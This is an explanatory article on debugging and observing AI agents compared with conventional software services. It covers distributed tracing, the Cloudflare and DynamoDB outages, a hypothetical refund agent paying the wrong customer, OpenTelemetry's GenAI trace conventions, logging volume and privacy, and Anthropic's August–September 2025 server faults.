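# Debugging and Observability of AI Agents Compared with Conventional Software Services

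## How conventional services are debugged, and what an agent adds

Debugging means finding out why software doesn't work as intended and fixing it. A software service, such as a search engine or a payment system, answers requests from many users around the clock, so engineers can seldom stop it to inspect it. They rely instead on data that the service emits as it runs. Observability is the extent to which those data let an outsider work out what is happening inside the service. The established methods suit failures that show up as errors, delays or crashes. An AI agent, a program in which a language model decides what to do next, can also do the wrong thing while finishing on time and reporting success.

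Rudolf Kalman introduced the term observability in 1960, according to IEEE's *Observability*, in control theory, the mathematics of steering physical systems such as aircraft and chemical reactors. In *On the General Theory of Control Systems*, he used "outputs" for the quantities an instrument can measure directly and "state" for the smallest set of numbers needed now to predict what the system will do later. A system is completely observable if measuring its output over a finite time determines every component of its state. For linear systems, algebra can test this. Suppose the state x is a list of n numbers, each time step multiplies it by a fixed matrix Φ, and the only instrument measures one weighted sum, b·x. Successive readings are b·x, b·Φx, b·Φ²x and so on. The first n readings give n equations in n unknowns, which have a unique solution only if the rows b, bΦ, …, bΦⁿ⁻¹ are linearly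 independent. If the rows are dependent, the state cannot be determined even with more readings.

For example, two leaking tanks might share one gauge that shows their total contents. The first tank keeps a fraction p of its water each hour, and the second keeps a fraction q. If the tanks now hold x₁ and x₂, the gauge reads x₁ + x₂ now and px₁ + qx₂ an hour later. Subtracting q times the first reading from the second leaves (p − q)x₁, from which an observer can calculate x₁ unless p equals q. In that case, the observer can't work out how much each tank holds, no matter how many readings they take.

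Software engineers use "observability" more loosely than Kalman did. The *Observability primer* from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets common formats for telemetry data, describes it as the ability to ask questions about a system from outside without knowing its inner workings. The primer's practical test is whether developers can troubleshoot a problem without first adding more instrumentation. Software engineers have no theorem for determining when they have recorded enough, but they still face Kalman's question of whether the available measurements determine what they want to know.

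### Telemetry, alerts and targets

Telemetry is the data a running system emits about itself. OpenTelemetry distinguishes several forms. A log is a timestamped message, such as a line recording that a server started handling a request for a page. A metric is a number aggregated over a period, such as requests per second or the share of processor time in use. A span describes one timed operation, with a name, a start, an end and attributes such as the page's address and the reply's status code. A trace is the set of spans that belong to a single request, linked so that an engineer can see which operation set off which.

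Traces became necessary when one request began to involve many machines. *Dapper, a Large-Scale Distributed Systems Tracing Infrastructure* (Sigelman, Barroso and colleagues, 2010) explains that a single web search at Google could need thousands of machines and many separate services. An engineer who saw only that searches were slow might have no idea which service was at fault, and might not even know which services were in use that week. Dapper, Google's tracing system, gives each request a trace identifier, and gives each span its own identifier and that of its parent. Suppose a front end calls servers B and C, and C must wait for D and E before it can reply. Dapper uses the identifiers to reconstruct these calls as a tree. If the whole request took 900 milliseconds and the span for E lasted 800, the engineer knows to investigate E.

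Sigelman and colleagues limited what Dapper records in two ways. It traces only a sample of requests, and they found that one in thousands was enough for many common uses. It also stores the names of the operations that servers request from one another but omits the content of the messages (the payload), because it may be private. Developers can add their own annotations if they need more. Both choices make sense when developers usually want to know why something is slow, but they suit agents less well because an agent's mistake is often in the content.

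Nobody can watch all these data, so engineers write rules that send a person an alert. Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems*, a chapter of the company's handbook on running large services, recommends four measurements above all: latency (how long a reply takes), traffic, errors, and saturation (how close the system is to its capacity). Engineers usually measure errors as an error rate, the share of requests that end in a technical failure. On the web, they identify these failures mainly by the reply's status code. A code of 200 means success, and codes from 500 upwards, written 5xx, mean that the server failed. Google recommends that alerts be few, urgent and actionable, and warns against waking anyone merely because "something seems a bit weird". This is sound advice for a team with too many false alarms, but it also discourages attention to failures whose only sign is that something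 seems slightly odd.

The number of errors to tolerate is a policy decision. Google's *Service Level Objectives* defines a service-level indicator as a measurement, such as the fraction of requests that succeed, and a service-level objective as a target for that measurement. A service-level agreement is a contract with consequences for missing the target. If the objective is that 99.9% of requests succeed each month, a service with ten million monthly requests has an error budget of 10,000 failures. A team that has exceeded its budget has reason to hold back new releases. Google adds that correctness, meaning whether the right answer came back, matters for every system, but that reliability engineers usually aren't responsible for meeting a target for it, because correctness often depends more on the data than on the infrastructure.

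### The Cloudflare outage of 18 November 2025

Cloudflare runs a network that sits between websites and their visitors, speeding up traffic and filtering out attacks. *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025) is a detailed postmortem published the day the network failed. All times in it are UTC.

At 11:05 Cloudflare's engineers changed the access permissions on a database cluster. The network later began returning 5xx errors to visitors, at 11:20 according to the postmortem's text and at 11:28 according to its timeline. An automated test detected the problem at 11:31, an engineer began to investigate at 11:32, and the team opened an incident call at 11:35. ThousandEyes (2025), an outside company that monitors internet services, also saw the failure within minutes. Sites that depend on Cloudflare were returning HTTP 500 errors, which pointed to a fault in the servers' processing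 rather than a broken network connection.

Detection had taken minutes, but diagnosis took about two hours, partly because the engineers first suspected the wrong causes. Workers KV, a data store that other Cloudflare products depend on, was responding badly, so the team tried to restore it by manipulating traffic and limiting accounts. But requests to Workers KV pass through Cloudflare's core proxy, the program that handles customer traffic, and the proxy had failed. Google notes that in a system with many layers, the same problem can be a symptom to one person and a cause to another.

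The engineers also suspected an attack. Errors surged, died away and surged again, which is unusual for an internal fault, and Cloudflare had recently faced a series of very large denial-of-service attacks. Then the company's status page went down too, although Cloudflare hosts it entirely outside its own infrastructure. That outage turned out to be a coincidence, but it led some of the team to think an attacker might be targeting both Cloudflare's systems and the status page.

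At 13:05 the engineers made Workers KV and Access, a login product, bypass the current version of the proxy, which reduced the damage. By 13:37 they were confident that the trigger was a configuration file belonging to Bot Management, the part of the proxy that estimates whether a request comes from a person or a program. At 14:24 they stopped the creation and distribution of new versions of the file and finished testing an old version. At 14:30 they deployed the old version worldwide, and most traffic recovered. Restarting the remaining services took until 17:06.

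The chain of causes is short and can be followed step by step. Bot Management uses a machine learning model that scores each request on about 60 traits, or features, which are listed in the configuration file. Every five minutes, a database query rebuilds the list from the columns of a particular table. The query did not specify which database the table was in, which was harmless while only one database containing it was visible to the query's account. The change at 11:05 made a second, underlying database visible, so the query returned duplicate columns and the file more than doubled in length. The proxy sets aside memory for at most 200 features. When it loaded a longer file, the check on the limit produced an error that the next instruction did not handle. The program then panicked, meaning that it aborted the work in hand, and the visitor received a 5xx reply.

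The same chain explains the fluctuation that had looked like an attack. Engineers were updating the database cluster gradually, so a query produced a bad file if it ran on an updated part and a good one if it ran elsewhere. Every five minutes the network could recover or fail again, until the whole cluster had the update and the failure became constant. Prince adds that Cloudflare's own debugging systems, which attach extra information to every unexpected error, used so much processor time that day that they slowed the network down.

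### What made the diagnosis possible

This investigation relied on several assumptions that engineers rarely state because they usually hold. One is that a failure produces a visible signal. Cloudflare's 5xx rate is normally very low, so the rise was obvious. But the same bad file also reached customers on an older version of the proxy, where it caused no errors. Instead, the old proxy gave every request a bot score of zero, so customers who had told Cloudflare to block bots would have turned away many real visitors.

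Amazon's cloud division had a similar problem a month earlier, when its database service DynamoDB failed. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes a small failure on the website where customers file support cases. Engineers had designed the site to bypass an account-data system whenever that system's responses were unsuccessful. During the outage the system responded, but with invalid data, so the bypass never took effect and the site locked out legitimate users.

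Silent wrong results are an old problem in conventional software. OpenTelemetry gives the example of a shop that is up 100% of the time but does not always add the black shoes to the basket when the customer clicks on them. Google counts a reply with status 200 and the wrong content as an error, and notes that only end-to-end tests can detect one. *Deriving Semantic Checkers from Tests to Detect Silent Failures in Production* (2025) presents a tool that reduces the work of writing such checks by turning a system's existing test code into checks that run continuously on the live system. On four widely used distributed systems, the resulting checkers caught 15 of 20 real silent failures that the researchers had reproduced. The approach works because developers had already specified the right results in their tests.

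Another assumption is that the same input gives the same result. A current Cloudflare proxy would panic every time it loaded a file with more than 200 features and would run with the old file, so engineers could test the old file and, within minutes, rely on it across the whole network. The assumption held less well in the DynamoDB failure, which depended on timing. One Amazon program writes plans that list which network addresses belong to DynamoDB, and several copies of a second program put the plans into effect. One copy, running unusually late, had checked at the start that its plan was newer than the one in force. By the time it acted, another copy had applied a far newer plan, which the late copy then overwrote. The faster copy next ran its routine clean-up of long-outdated plans and deleted the one that the late copy had just put into effect, which removed every address for DynamoDB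 in that region. With different timing, the same programs would have done no harm. Even so, AWS engineers traced the outage to the address records within 50 minutes, by 12:38 a.m., and could later set out the order of events that caused it.

The investigators also assumed that a person could read the cause. This was true at Cloudflare, where the causes were a missing condition in a query, a limit of 200, and an error that nobody had planned for. In large systems, the cause is not always so easy to read. Beyer, Jones and colleagues (2026) open a chapter of *Site Reliability Engineering, 2nd Edition* by asking what happens when a major outage occurs without any single component failing. They begin with a day in 2019 when people searching Google Maps for places in Japan mostly could not find them. The fault in such an outage lies in how the parts work together, which is harder to pinpoint than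 a line of code, though engineers can still describe it in terms of parts they designed.

Last, a rollback restores the old behaviour. Cloudflare ended the main failure by restoring a known good file, even though the faulty query was still in place. A backlog of login attempts then overwhelmed the customer dashboard until about 15:30. Recovery was harder at Amazon, because the deletion had left its address system in a state that the automation could not repair, and operators had to correct it by hand.

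### Agents, harnesses and tools

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces text to follow it, using numerical settings learned in training. An agent is a language model that works in a loop, choosing actions, calling tools and reading the results until it stops. The harness is the ordinary software around the model. It builds the prompt, which is the full text the model receives for one call. The prompt contains the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, descriptions of the available tools, and a record of what has happened so far. A tool is a function the harness can run for the model, such as a database search, a payment or a command on a computer. The model only writes text. When that text names a tool and supplies values for it, the harness runs the tool and adds the result to the next prompt. A run is one pass from the request to the final answer or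 action, and a step is a single model call or tool call within it.

A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each next token it computes a probability for every entry in its vocabulary, given all the text so far, and the software draws one token from that distribution. The drawn token becomes part of the text, so one unusual draw can send everything after it in another direction. (Always taking the most probable token reduces the variation but does not reliably remove it, for reasons that lie in how servers run the models.)

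Conventional services can be nondeterministic, as the DynamoDB outage shows, and OpenTelemetry mentions nondeterministic problems as a common feature of distributed systems. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) therefore overstates the contrast with agents when it describes traditional software as deterministic, with the same input producing the same output. Still, unwanted variation in a conventional service is usually a defect that engineers can find and remove, while in an agent the variation comes from the normal way of producing text. The paper makes a stronger point about the length of runs. Agents that fix problems in software projects often take more than 40 steps, and a misreading in an early step can affect all the later ones and become visible only at the end. An agent may carry on after a mistake, whereas a traditional program may throw an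 exception at the point where it fails.

### A refund to the wrong customer

Suppose an online shop lets an agent handle refunds by email. Anna Berg writes that her kettle arrived broken, asks for her money back, and signs as "A. Berg". The model reads the email and requests a customer search for that name. The search returns two records, Anders Berg and Anna Berg. The model picks Anders and requests his orders, which happen to include the same kettle at 60 euros. It then requests a refund of 60 euros to Anders, the payment service issues it, and the model sends Anna a polite reply saying that the money is on its way.

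The run made four model calls and three tool calls, and all seven returned HTTP 200 in the usual time. The error rate for that minute was zero. The payment service's check passed because Anders's account existed and he had paid 60 euros for a kettle. The shop may not learn of the mistake until Anna writes again a week later, and Anders may never write. This is a judgement error, a run that completes without technical failure but whose answer or action is wrong or unwanted.

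If an engineer investigating Anna's complaint gives her first email to the agent again, the agent may well choose the right record, perhaps nine times out of ten, so one good rerun does not show that the fault has gone. Reading the code will not reveal a faulty line either. The search function correctly returned both customers, the payment function correctly paid the account it was given, and the prompt included the instruction to refund the customer who had written. The model made the wrong choice in the third step, through a calculation over a vast number of learned settings, none of which is a rule to take the first record. If the harness stored the contents of each step, the engineer can at least see that the model received both names and picked Anders. A Dapper-style trace, which has operation names and timings but no payload, would show seven spans with no errors.

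Rolling back would not help much either. Nobody had deployed anything that morning, so no earlier version is known to choose correctly, and restoring an older version would not recover the 60 euros.

The agent still differs from conventional software only in degree. The old Cloudflare proxy also gave wrong results without an error, but it gave every request the same wrong score, so customers could notice and report a sudden wave of blocked visitors, whereas the refund agent pays Anders by mistake and then serves the next customer correctly. The shop could also treat this failure as an ordinary bug in the payment tool, which accepts any customer number it receives, and add a check that the sender's email address matches the one on the account. That check would take a few lines of conventional code and stop this mistake for good, but the agent could still refund the wrong one of Anna's own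 orders. It could also accept a complaint that the shop's staff would have turned down, though even two employees might disagree about the right answer in such a case.

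## What is recorded when an agent runs

The engineer investigating the refund to Anders Berg needs the contents of each step, but the harness may well not have stored them by default. Formats for agent traces are not yet settled. The most prominent public attempt at a common format, OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI, leaves contents out unless a developer chooses to record them. The conventions define which operations in a run should have a span and the names of the attributes each span should have, so that one monitoring tool can read traces from different agents.

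OpenTelemetry used to publish these conventions alongside those for ordinary services. On 5 May it opened a separate repository for them (OpenTelemetry, 2026), and a short notice, OpenTelemetry's *Moved*, has replaced the old pages. TrueFoundry, a company that sells software for running AI systems, found no official release in the repository as of 21 August 2026. On 4 December the software developer Holloran (2026) reported in *Tracing LLM Calls with OpenTelemetry* that everything in the repository still had the status "Development", which means that names can change. At least one seems to have changed already. Before the move, the attribute for tokens written to a provider's cache was `gen_ai.usage.cache_creation.input_tokens`, but Holloran gives it as `gen_ai.usage.cache_write.input_tokens`, so a dashboard that looks for the old name would show nothing.

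### The refund run as a trace

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines an `invoke_agent` span for each call to an agent, usually one run. Inside it, every model call has a span, normally named `chat` followed by the model's name, and every tool call has an `execute_tool` span. Other span types cover creating an agent on a remote service and retrieving documents.

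Only two attributes are always required on an agent span: the kind of operation and the provider. Others are required when they exist, such as the agent's name and version, the model requested, and a conversation identifier. The conventions recommend recording the number of input and output tokens, the model that replied, the reason it stopped generating, and settings such as temperature, which controls how random the choice of tokens is. Recording the system instructions, the messages sent to the model and the messages it returned is "opt-in".

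The table shows the refund run in this form, with made-up durations, token counts and customer numbers. An ordinary service trace has no fields for the columns marked † and would also lack the model's name and settings.

| Span | Duration | Tokens in / out † | Stopped because † | Contents † |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `invoke_agent refund-agent` | 5.6 s | 6,710 / 153 | | Anna's email, and the reply to her |
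| ↳ `chat example-model` | 1.1 s | 1,400 / 30 | `tool_calls` | Instructions, tool descriptions and the email signed "A. Berg"; the model requests a search for that name |
| ↳ `execute_tool search_customers` | 0.08 s | | | "A. Berg" returns Anders Berg (4471) and Anna Berg (8203) |
| ↳ `chat example-model` | 1.0 s | 1,550 / 28 | `tool_calls` | All of the above; the model requests the orders of customer 4471 |
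| ↳ `execute_tool list_orders` | 0.12 s | | | 4471 returns a list that includes a kettle at 60 euros |
| ↳ `chat example-model` | 1.2 s | 1,840 / 35 | `tool_calls` | All of the above; the model requests a refund of 60 euros to 4471 |
| ↳ `execute_tool issue_refund` | 0.45 s | | | 4471 and 60 euros; the payment service accepts |
| ↳ `chat example-model` | 1.6 s | 1,920 / 60 | `stop` | All of the above; the model tells Anna that her money is on its way |

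The names, durations and token counts show nothing wrong. The token counts rise from call to call because each prompt repeats everything so far. The model stopped three times to request a tool and once because it had finished, as expected. Honeycomb, which sells an observability product, advises developers to copy a failed tool call's error status to the span above it, but no call failed here. Only the last column shows that the model requested orders for 4471 after receiving both records.

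The last column also helps to decide what to repair. If the stored search result included each customer's email address, the model had the information it needed to pick Anna but failed to use it. If the result held only names and numbers, the model had much less information, and the shop should change the search tool first.

With default settings, the engineer would not have that column. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* explains that telemetry for generative AI normally includes model names, token counts and durations, but not prompt content or tool arguments, because these can be sensitive. According to Holloran, the setting that controls this, `OTEL_INSTRUMENTATION_GENAI_CAPTURE_CONTENT`, defaults to `NO_CONTENT`. Dapper also omits payloads because they can be sensitive.

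Values recorded under the same attribute name can also mean different things. Providers cache recently used prompt text so that the model needn't process it again, and they charge less for it. Suppose a prompt has 100,000 tokens, of which 95,000 come from the cache. According to Holloran, OpenAI would report 100,000 prompt tokens, while Anthropic would report 5,000 as `input_tokens` and the rest separately. The convention calls for the total, so a developer who copies each provider's number straight into the shared attribute gets a chart that makes the Anthropic call look much cheaper than it was.

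### Recording from inside and from outside

Most logging of agents happens inside the harness. Developers add instrumentation, code that opens a span before a model or tool call and closes it afterwards. This takes little work in common cases. Greptime (2026), a database company, shows a single line of Python that instruments all calls to OpenAI's models, though the developer must enable prompt capture separately. Instrumenting agent frameworks, the libraries from which developers build harnesses, takes more work. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) describes how engineers must find where to attach code in the framework, match the framework's operations to the conventions, test the output, and update the instrumentation as the framework changes. OpenTelemetry has been testing whether a team of agents can do much of this,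 with engineers reviewing the plan and the code.

Some suppliers now provide traces themselves. *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack* (Smith, 2026) reports that Anthropic added trace export to its developer platform in public beta in October 2026. The export covers both direct calls to Anthropic's models and agents that the company hosts.

Instrumentation does not record what happens outside the code it wraps. Suppose a coding agent runs a command that starts a script, and the script deletes a folder. The `execute_tool` span may contain the command and its output, but not the deletion. This is a large gap for coding agents, because one of their most used tools runs any command the model writes.

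The alternative is to intercept traffic at the harness's boundary. A company can route every model request through a gateway, a server that copies each prompt and reply as it passes. It can similarly intercept the protocol that connects agents to outside tools, or monitor activity from the operating system. OpenTelemetry (2026) released version 1.0.0 of a tool that takes the operating system approach using eBPF, a Linux facility for running small monitoring programs inside the operating system's core. The tool captures request rates, errors, delays and connections between services without any change to an application's source code. AgentSight, a research system, uses eBPF to read an agent's exchanges with its model at the encryption library. It also monitors the agent's effects on the system, so it could record the folder's deletion.

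An outside observer lacks context. The operating system can record that a process deleted a folder at 14:02:11, but if three runs were active at that moment, someone still has to work out which run, and which model call within it, led to the deletion. Interception can also give a wrong idea of what the model knew. If a tool returns 500 customer records and the harness passes on only the first 50 to save space, an observer at the tool's boundary sees 450 records that the model didn't receive. The shortened list is visible at the model gateway.

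*Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviews 90 studies published between 2024 and August 2026. It finds that most logging approaches record from inside the agent, and only a few also observe it from outside. The survey excludes industrial documentation without enough technical and empirical detail, so it is a better guide to research prototypes than to commercial products.

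Systems with several agents also need a record of the messages between agents. Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues (2026), in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering*, built a tool that records a span for sending each message and another for receiving it, and can inject faults at the same points. When they added a one-second delay to the first model call of a simple two-agent system, runs took about one second longer. With the same delay, runs of ChatDev, a more elaborate system in which agents write software together, were 48 seconds longer on average, with a median of 14 seconds. The researchers think the delay spread through later steps, but ordinary variation seems at least as likely to have caused much of the increase, since two runs of the same task can contain different numbers of model calls even without an added delay. For the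 same reason, engineers can't compare a bad agent trace with a good one line by line, as they often can with traces from a conventional service.

### Gaps in a detailed log

Wang and colleagues compare logging approaches by ten criteria. Three concern where recording takes place: across a whole run, at individual model and tool calls, and in communication between agents or components. Five concern what the record includes: the context of the run, inputs and results, measurements such as time and tokens, reasoning, and permissions. The other two are instrumentation and interception.

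The refund trace covers most of this list. It includes the run and its calls, with inputs, results and measurements, and there was no second agent to communicate with. It contains no reasoning or permissions, which is typical, since the survey found both in only a minority of approaches. Wang and colleagues therefore warn that detailed logs do not necessarily provide sufficient evidence. Logging software can capture timings, inputs and outputs directly, but it can record reasons and permissions only if some part of the system makes them explicit.

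The refund trace shows that the payment service accepted customer 4471, but not whether the agent had permission to refund any customer or only the one who had written. An engineer therefore can't tell from the trace whether the payment tool enforced its rule badly or had no rule at all, and would have to check the tool's code as it stood on the day of the refund.

Reasoning is harder to get because providers often withhold or summarise the intermediate reasoning that many models write before they answer. In *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues examined the logs that two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, keep by default on a developer's computer. Both logs contain the user's messages, tool arguments, tool results and the text shown to the user, but the reasoning is encrypted. Codex also reports the length of the reasoning, which made up 36.8 million of the 90.1 million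 tokens that its models wrote, or about 41%. Developers thus pay for a lot of text that they can't read when something goes wrong. Even if they could read it, it might not give a truthful account of the model's choice. Some researchers have tried to reconstruct reasoning from inputs and outputs, but the result is another model's inference, and an investigator shouldn't treat it as part of the record.

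A trace may also lack version information. A developer often requests a model by a general name, and the provider picks a particular version. The conventions have separate attributes for the requested model and the one that replied, with `gpt-4` and `gpt-4-0613` as examples. An agent's version, though, appears only if the application supplies it. If the shop rewrites its standing instructions on Tuesday but leaves the version at 1.0.0, Monday's and Wednesday's runs appear to come from the same agent unless the trace includes the instructions.

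### Volume and sampling

TraceLab gives an idea of how much is recorded. Zhu and colleagues collected it from 43 developers, mostly between autumn 2025 and June 2026. It holds 4,265 sessions, with 357,161 model calls and 432,510 tool calls. A session is a continuing conversation that may include many requests. The average session had about 84 model calls and 101 tool calls, but a few very long sessions raise these averages. The median session had 25 tool calls, and one in a hundred had more than 1,400.

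*Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study from Microsoft, analysed sampled traces from one week of GitHub Copilot, the company's coding assistant. Vaughan's summary, *87% Agent, 13% Human*, reports 13.5 million sessions, 760.5 million model calls and 774.7 million tool calls. Dividing the totals gives about 56 model calls per session, but Vaughan reports a mean of 40.6 and doesn't explain the difference. The median was 15. By any of these figures, one session produces dozens of spans, and the sampled week produced about 1.5 billion.

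The spans are small, but their contents take up a lot of space, particularly if the harness stores the whole prompt with every model call. Suppose each of n steps adds the same amount of text, a. The prompts then have lengths a, 2a, 3a, ..., na, which add up to a·n(n + 1)/2. Storing only the new text takes a·n. Full prompts therefore need (n + 1)/2 times as much space, or about 42 times for a session of 84 model calls.

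TraceLab's real figures also show how much space storing only new text can save. Its prompts totalled 54.9 billion tokens, of which the providers processed only 2.34 billion afresh and took the rest from their caches. At roughly four bytes per token, the full prompts would fill 220 gigabytes, or about 50 megabytes per session, and the fresh part about 2 megabytes per session. The actual saving would be even larger, because some of the tokens processed afresh were old text that had dropped out of the cache. At the same rate, the 44.9 trillion prompt tokens in the Copilot data would take up 180 terabytes before compression.

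If a log stores only what is new at each step, an engineer can't rebuild a prompt from it once the harness has removed text. When a conversation nears the maximum length a model can take, the harness replaces the earlier part with a summary, a step called compaction. Zhu and colleagues found at least one compaction in 9.7% of sessions. Codex also makes smaller cuts, and in 31% of the steps that began with a user's message, the prompt was shorter than the one before. An engineer who saw only the additions would think the model still had an instruction that the harness had cut, so the harness has to log its cuts and summaries as well.

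The other way to save space is to keep fewer runs. Dapper's sparse sampling works because a slow server delays many requests, and a few of them are enough to find it. An agent's mistakes may be scattered. Suppose the shop's agent handles 2,000 refunds a day and pays the wrong customer in 1 of every 500, or four a day. If the shop keeps one run in a thousand, it will capture one of these mistakes about every 250 days, and when Anna complains, there is a 0.1% chance that it kept her run.

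A more selective sampling rule helps only if its criteria are related to the mistake. OpenTelemetry recommends recording the operation, provider, requested model and server address when a span starts, so that software can use them to decide whether to keep the trace. None of these distinguishes Anna's run from the others. A system can also wait until runs have ended and keep every one that was slow or returned an error, but hers was not slow and returned no error. The shop would do better to keep every run that moved money, which is easy to detect from the tool's name. It should also use the conversation identifier to keep or drop all the requests in a long conversation together, since a misunderstanding in the first request may not cause harm until the ninth.

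### Privacy, security and legal duties

Privacy, security and size limits are all reasons not to record everything. Customers put names, addresses and health problems into their messages, tools return more personal data, and a coding agent may read a file that contains passwords. Recording this data creates a second copy, and Holloran points out that a company's tracing vendor probably has looser access controls than its database. He adds that long prompts exceed the size limits many tracing systems set for an attribute. An earlier version of the conventions, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations*, allowed instrumentation to capture prompts as long as developers could turn capture off, and gave privacy as one reason. The current version requires prompt capture to be off unless developers turn it on.

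There are several compromises, and some leave a more useful record than others. According to Holloran, the conventions suggest that live systems upload contents to separate storage, where a company can set stricter access rules than it does for the trace. Seyedghorban and colleagues store a short preview of each message and a hash, a fingerprint computed from the full text. Identical texts have identical hashes, so an engineer can check whether two runs received the same prompt without being able to read it. Hashes protect short values poorly, because anyone who knows the format of the tool's arguments can compute the hash for every customer number and see which one matches. That would identify the mistake in Anna's case, but it would also let a curious employee recover customer numbers.

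Automatic redaction can destroy evidence of a mistake. If a search returns two customers and the model picks the wrong one, software that replaces every personal name with "NAME" will record only that the search returned NAME and NAME and the model picked NAME. Consistent pseudonyms, such as C17 for one customer and C42 for the other, would preserve the mistake while hiding who was involved. Zhu and colleagues used stable pseudonyms for users and projects when they published TraceLab, but they removed the text of all messages and tool results and kept only its length. Researchers can use the data to study cost and speed in detail, but not to find out which sessions ended in a wrong answer. Even a model's own developer may face such limits, as Anthropic's engineers did in 2025 when privacy controls restricted which conversations they could examine.

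How long a company keeps recorded contents matters as much as who can read them. Because Anna wrote again after a week, a shop that deletes contents after three days would have had nothing to show the engineer. A shop that keeps them for 60 days could investigate most complaints and still limit what a thief could take.

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires that high-risk AI systems be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the systems operate. Articles 19 and 26 require the companies that supply or use these systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly on data protection, provides otherwise. These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to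 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

An agent that only handles refunds probably falls outside the high-risk category. Even for high-risk systems, Article 12 sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. It doesn't mention prompts, tool results or model versions, so a company that uses an agent to screen job applicants has to decide for itself whether its logs are enough to work out why the agent rejected a particular person.

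## Server faults that made Claude worse in August and September 2025

Even a full trace of an agent records only the prompt sent to the model and the text that came back, not the computation in between, which runs on the provider's servers. In August and September 2025, three faults on Anthropic's servers made its Claude models give worse answers, and the company took about a month to find and fix the oldest fault. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published on 17 September, describes the faults in more technical detail than the company usually shares.

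### From the first complaints to the fixes

On 5 August, a routing error began sending 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4's requests to the wrong servers. Anthropic had configured those servers because it was about to offer Sonnet 4 with a context window (the most text a model can take in at once) of one million tokens. The misrouted requests got worse answers, although Anthropic doesn't explain why servers set up for long prompts handled short ones badly.

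Users started to complain in early August. Their reports looked like the usual variation in feedback, and Anthropic began to investigate only in late August, when the complaints had become more frequent and persistent. Around the same time, two more deployments went wrong. On 25 August, engineers misconfigured servers that run Claude on TPUs, Google's AI chips. An optimisation meant to save time occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should hardly ever appear. An answer to a question in English might include a Thai word, and code might contain an obvious syntax error. This affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September. The other deployment, which Anthropic dates to 25 August in one place and 26 August in another, changed how the software selects tokens and triggered a compiler fault. It affected Haiku 3.5, and Anthropic believes it may also have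 affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3.

On 29 August, a change to load balancing, which spreads requests over servers, sent many more short requests to the long-context servers. Complaints jumped that day, but the engineers didn't immediately connect them with such a routine change. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted.

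The routing was also "sticky", meaning that once a request had reached the wrong server, follow-up requests tended to go to the same server. If each of the 84 model calls in an average TraceLab session had an independent 0.8% chance of being misrouted, about half of such sessions would contain at least one misrouted call, and few would contain more than two. Sticky routing concentrates the misrouted calls in fewer sessions, so some users had an agent that kept performing badly while others noticed nothing.

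Engineers reversed the TPU misconfiguration on 2 September. On 4 September they corrected the routing and rolled back the token-selection change for Haiku 3.5. In the status posts collected as *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic described the misrouting and the Haiku 3.5 fault on 9 September and said it was still monitoring reports about Opus 4.1. It added Opus 3 on 12 September. It did not mention stray characters in any of the posts, so a developer whose Opus 4.1 agent had written Thai into a file in late August had no official explanation until the postmortem.

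### How the most probable token disappeared

The compiler fault is the most instructive of the three because an earlier repair had been hiding it. Before the software draws Claude's next token, it discards the unlikely ones through top-p sampling, which keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to a threshold, typically 0.99 or 0.999. This requires sorting the tokens by probability, which is awkward because Anthropic splits each model across tens of chips or more, so the probabilities are on different chips.

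Claude's models compute these probabilities in bf16, a 16-bit number format that keeps two or three significant digits. The TPU's vector processor works natively in fp32, a 32-bit format that keeps about seven, so XLA, the compiler that turns the program into instructions for the chip, by default converts some operations to fp32 to save time. Two operations in the same calculation can then use differently rounded versions of the same number.

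In a simplified example with invented numbers, the most probable token has a probability of 0.4010, which rounds to about 0.4004 in bf16. One operation computes the highest probability in fp32 and gets 0.4010. The next operation keeps every token whose probability is at least that high, but it uses the bf16 values, so it discards the most probable token because 0.4004 is below 0.4010.

Anthropic's engineers had seen this symptom in December 2024, when the TPU code occasionally dropped the most probable token at temperature zero, the setting at which the software should always choose that token. They added a workaround for that case. By August 2025, they had traced the symptom to the mismatch in precision, which was intended compiler behaviour. They rewrote the sampling code to remove the mismatch, and they also removed the workaround because the cause seemed to be gone.

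That exposed a fault in another operation, approximate top-k, which finds the k most probable tokens. It saves time by tolerating mistakes among the least probable of them, which should do little harm because the software rarely picks those tokens. But for certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests a server processes together), the operation returned completely wrong results and could drop the most probable token. If a closing bracket has a probability of 98% and is dropped, the software has to choose from tokens that share the remaining 2%, and the code it writes probably won't run.

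The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. The fault also came and went depending on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were on. The engineers eventually isolated a small program that they could send to the XLA team. It reproduced the error but gave correct results on a CPU. They also found that exact top-k was no longer as slow as before, so they switched to it and moved some other operations to fp32. They could not reproduce the fault on Sonnet 4 but rolled back the change there as a precaution. It is unknown whether the fault ever harmed that model, because Sonnet 4 had two other faults at the time.

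### Why detection took weeks

These were ordinary software faults in a routing rule, a server setting and a compiler. Cloudflare's fault caused a surge of 5xx errors, but Claude's servers kept returning answers, some of which were worse than usual.

Before releasing a change widely, Anthropic normally runs benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance measurements and spot checks, and tries the change on a small "canary" group. The evaluations did not detect the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. An agent that writes a broken line of code, reads the error message and repairs the line can still pass a test that scores only the finished program, even though a user would have waited longer and seen the mistake.

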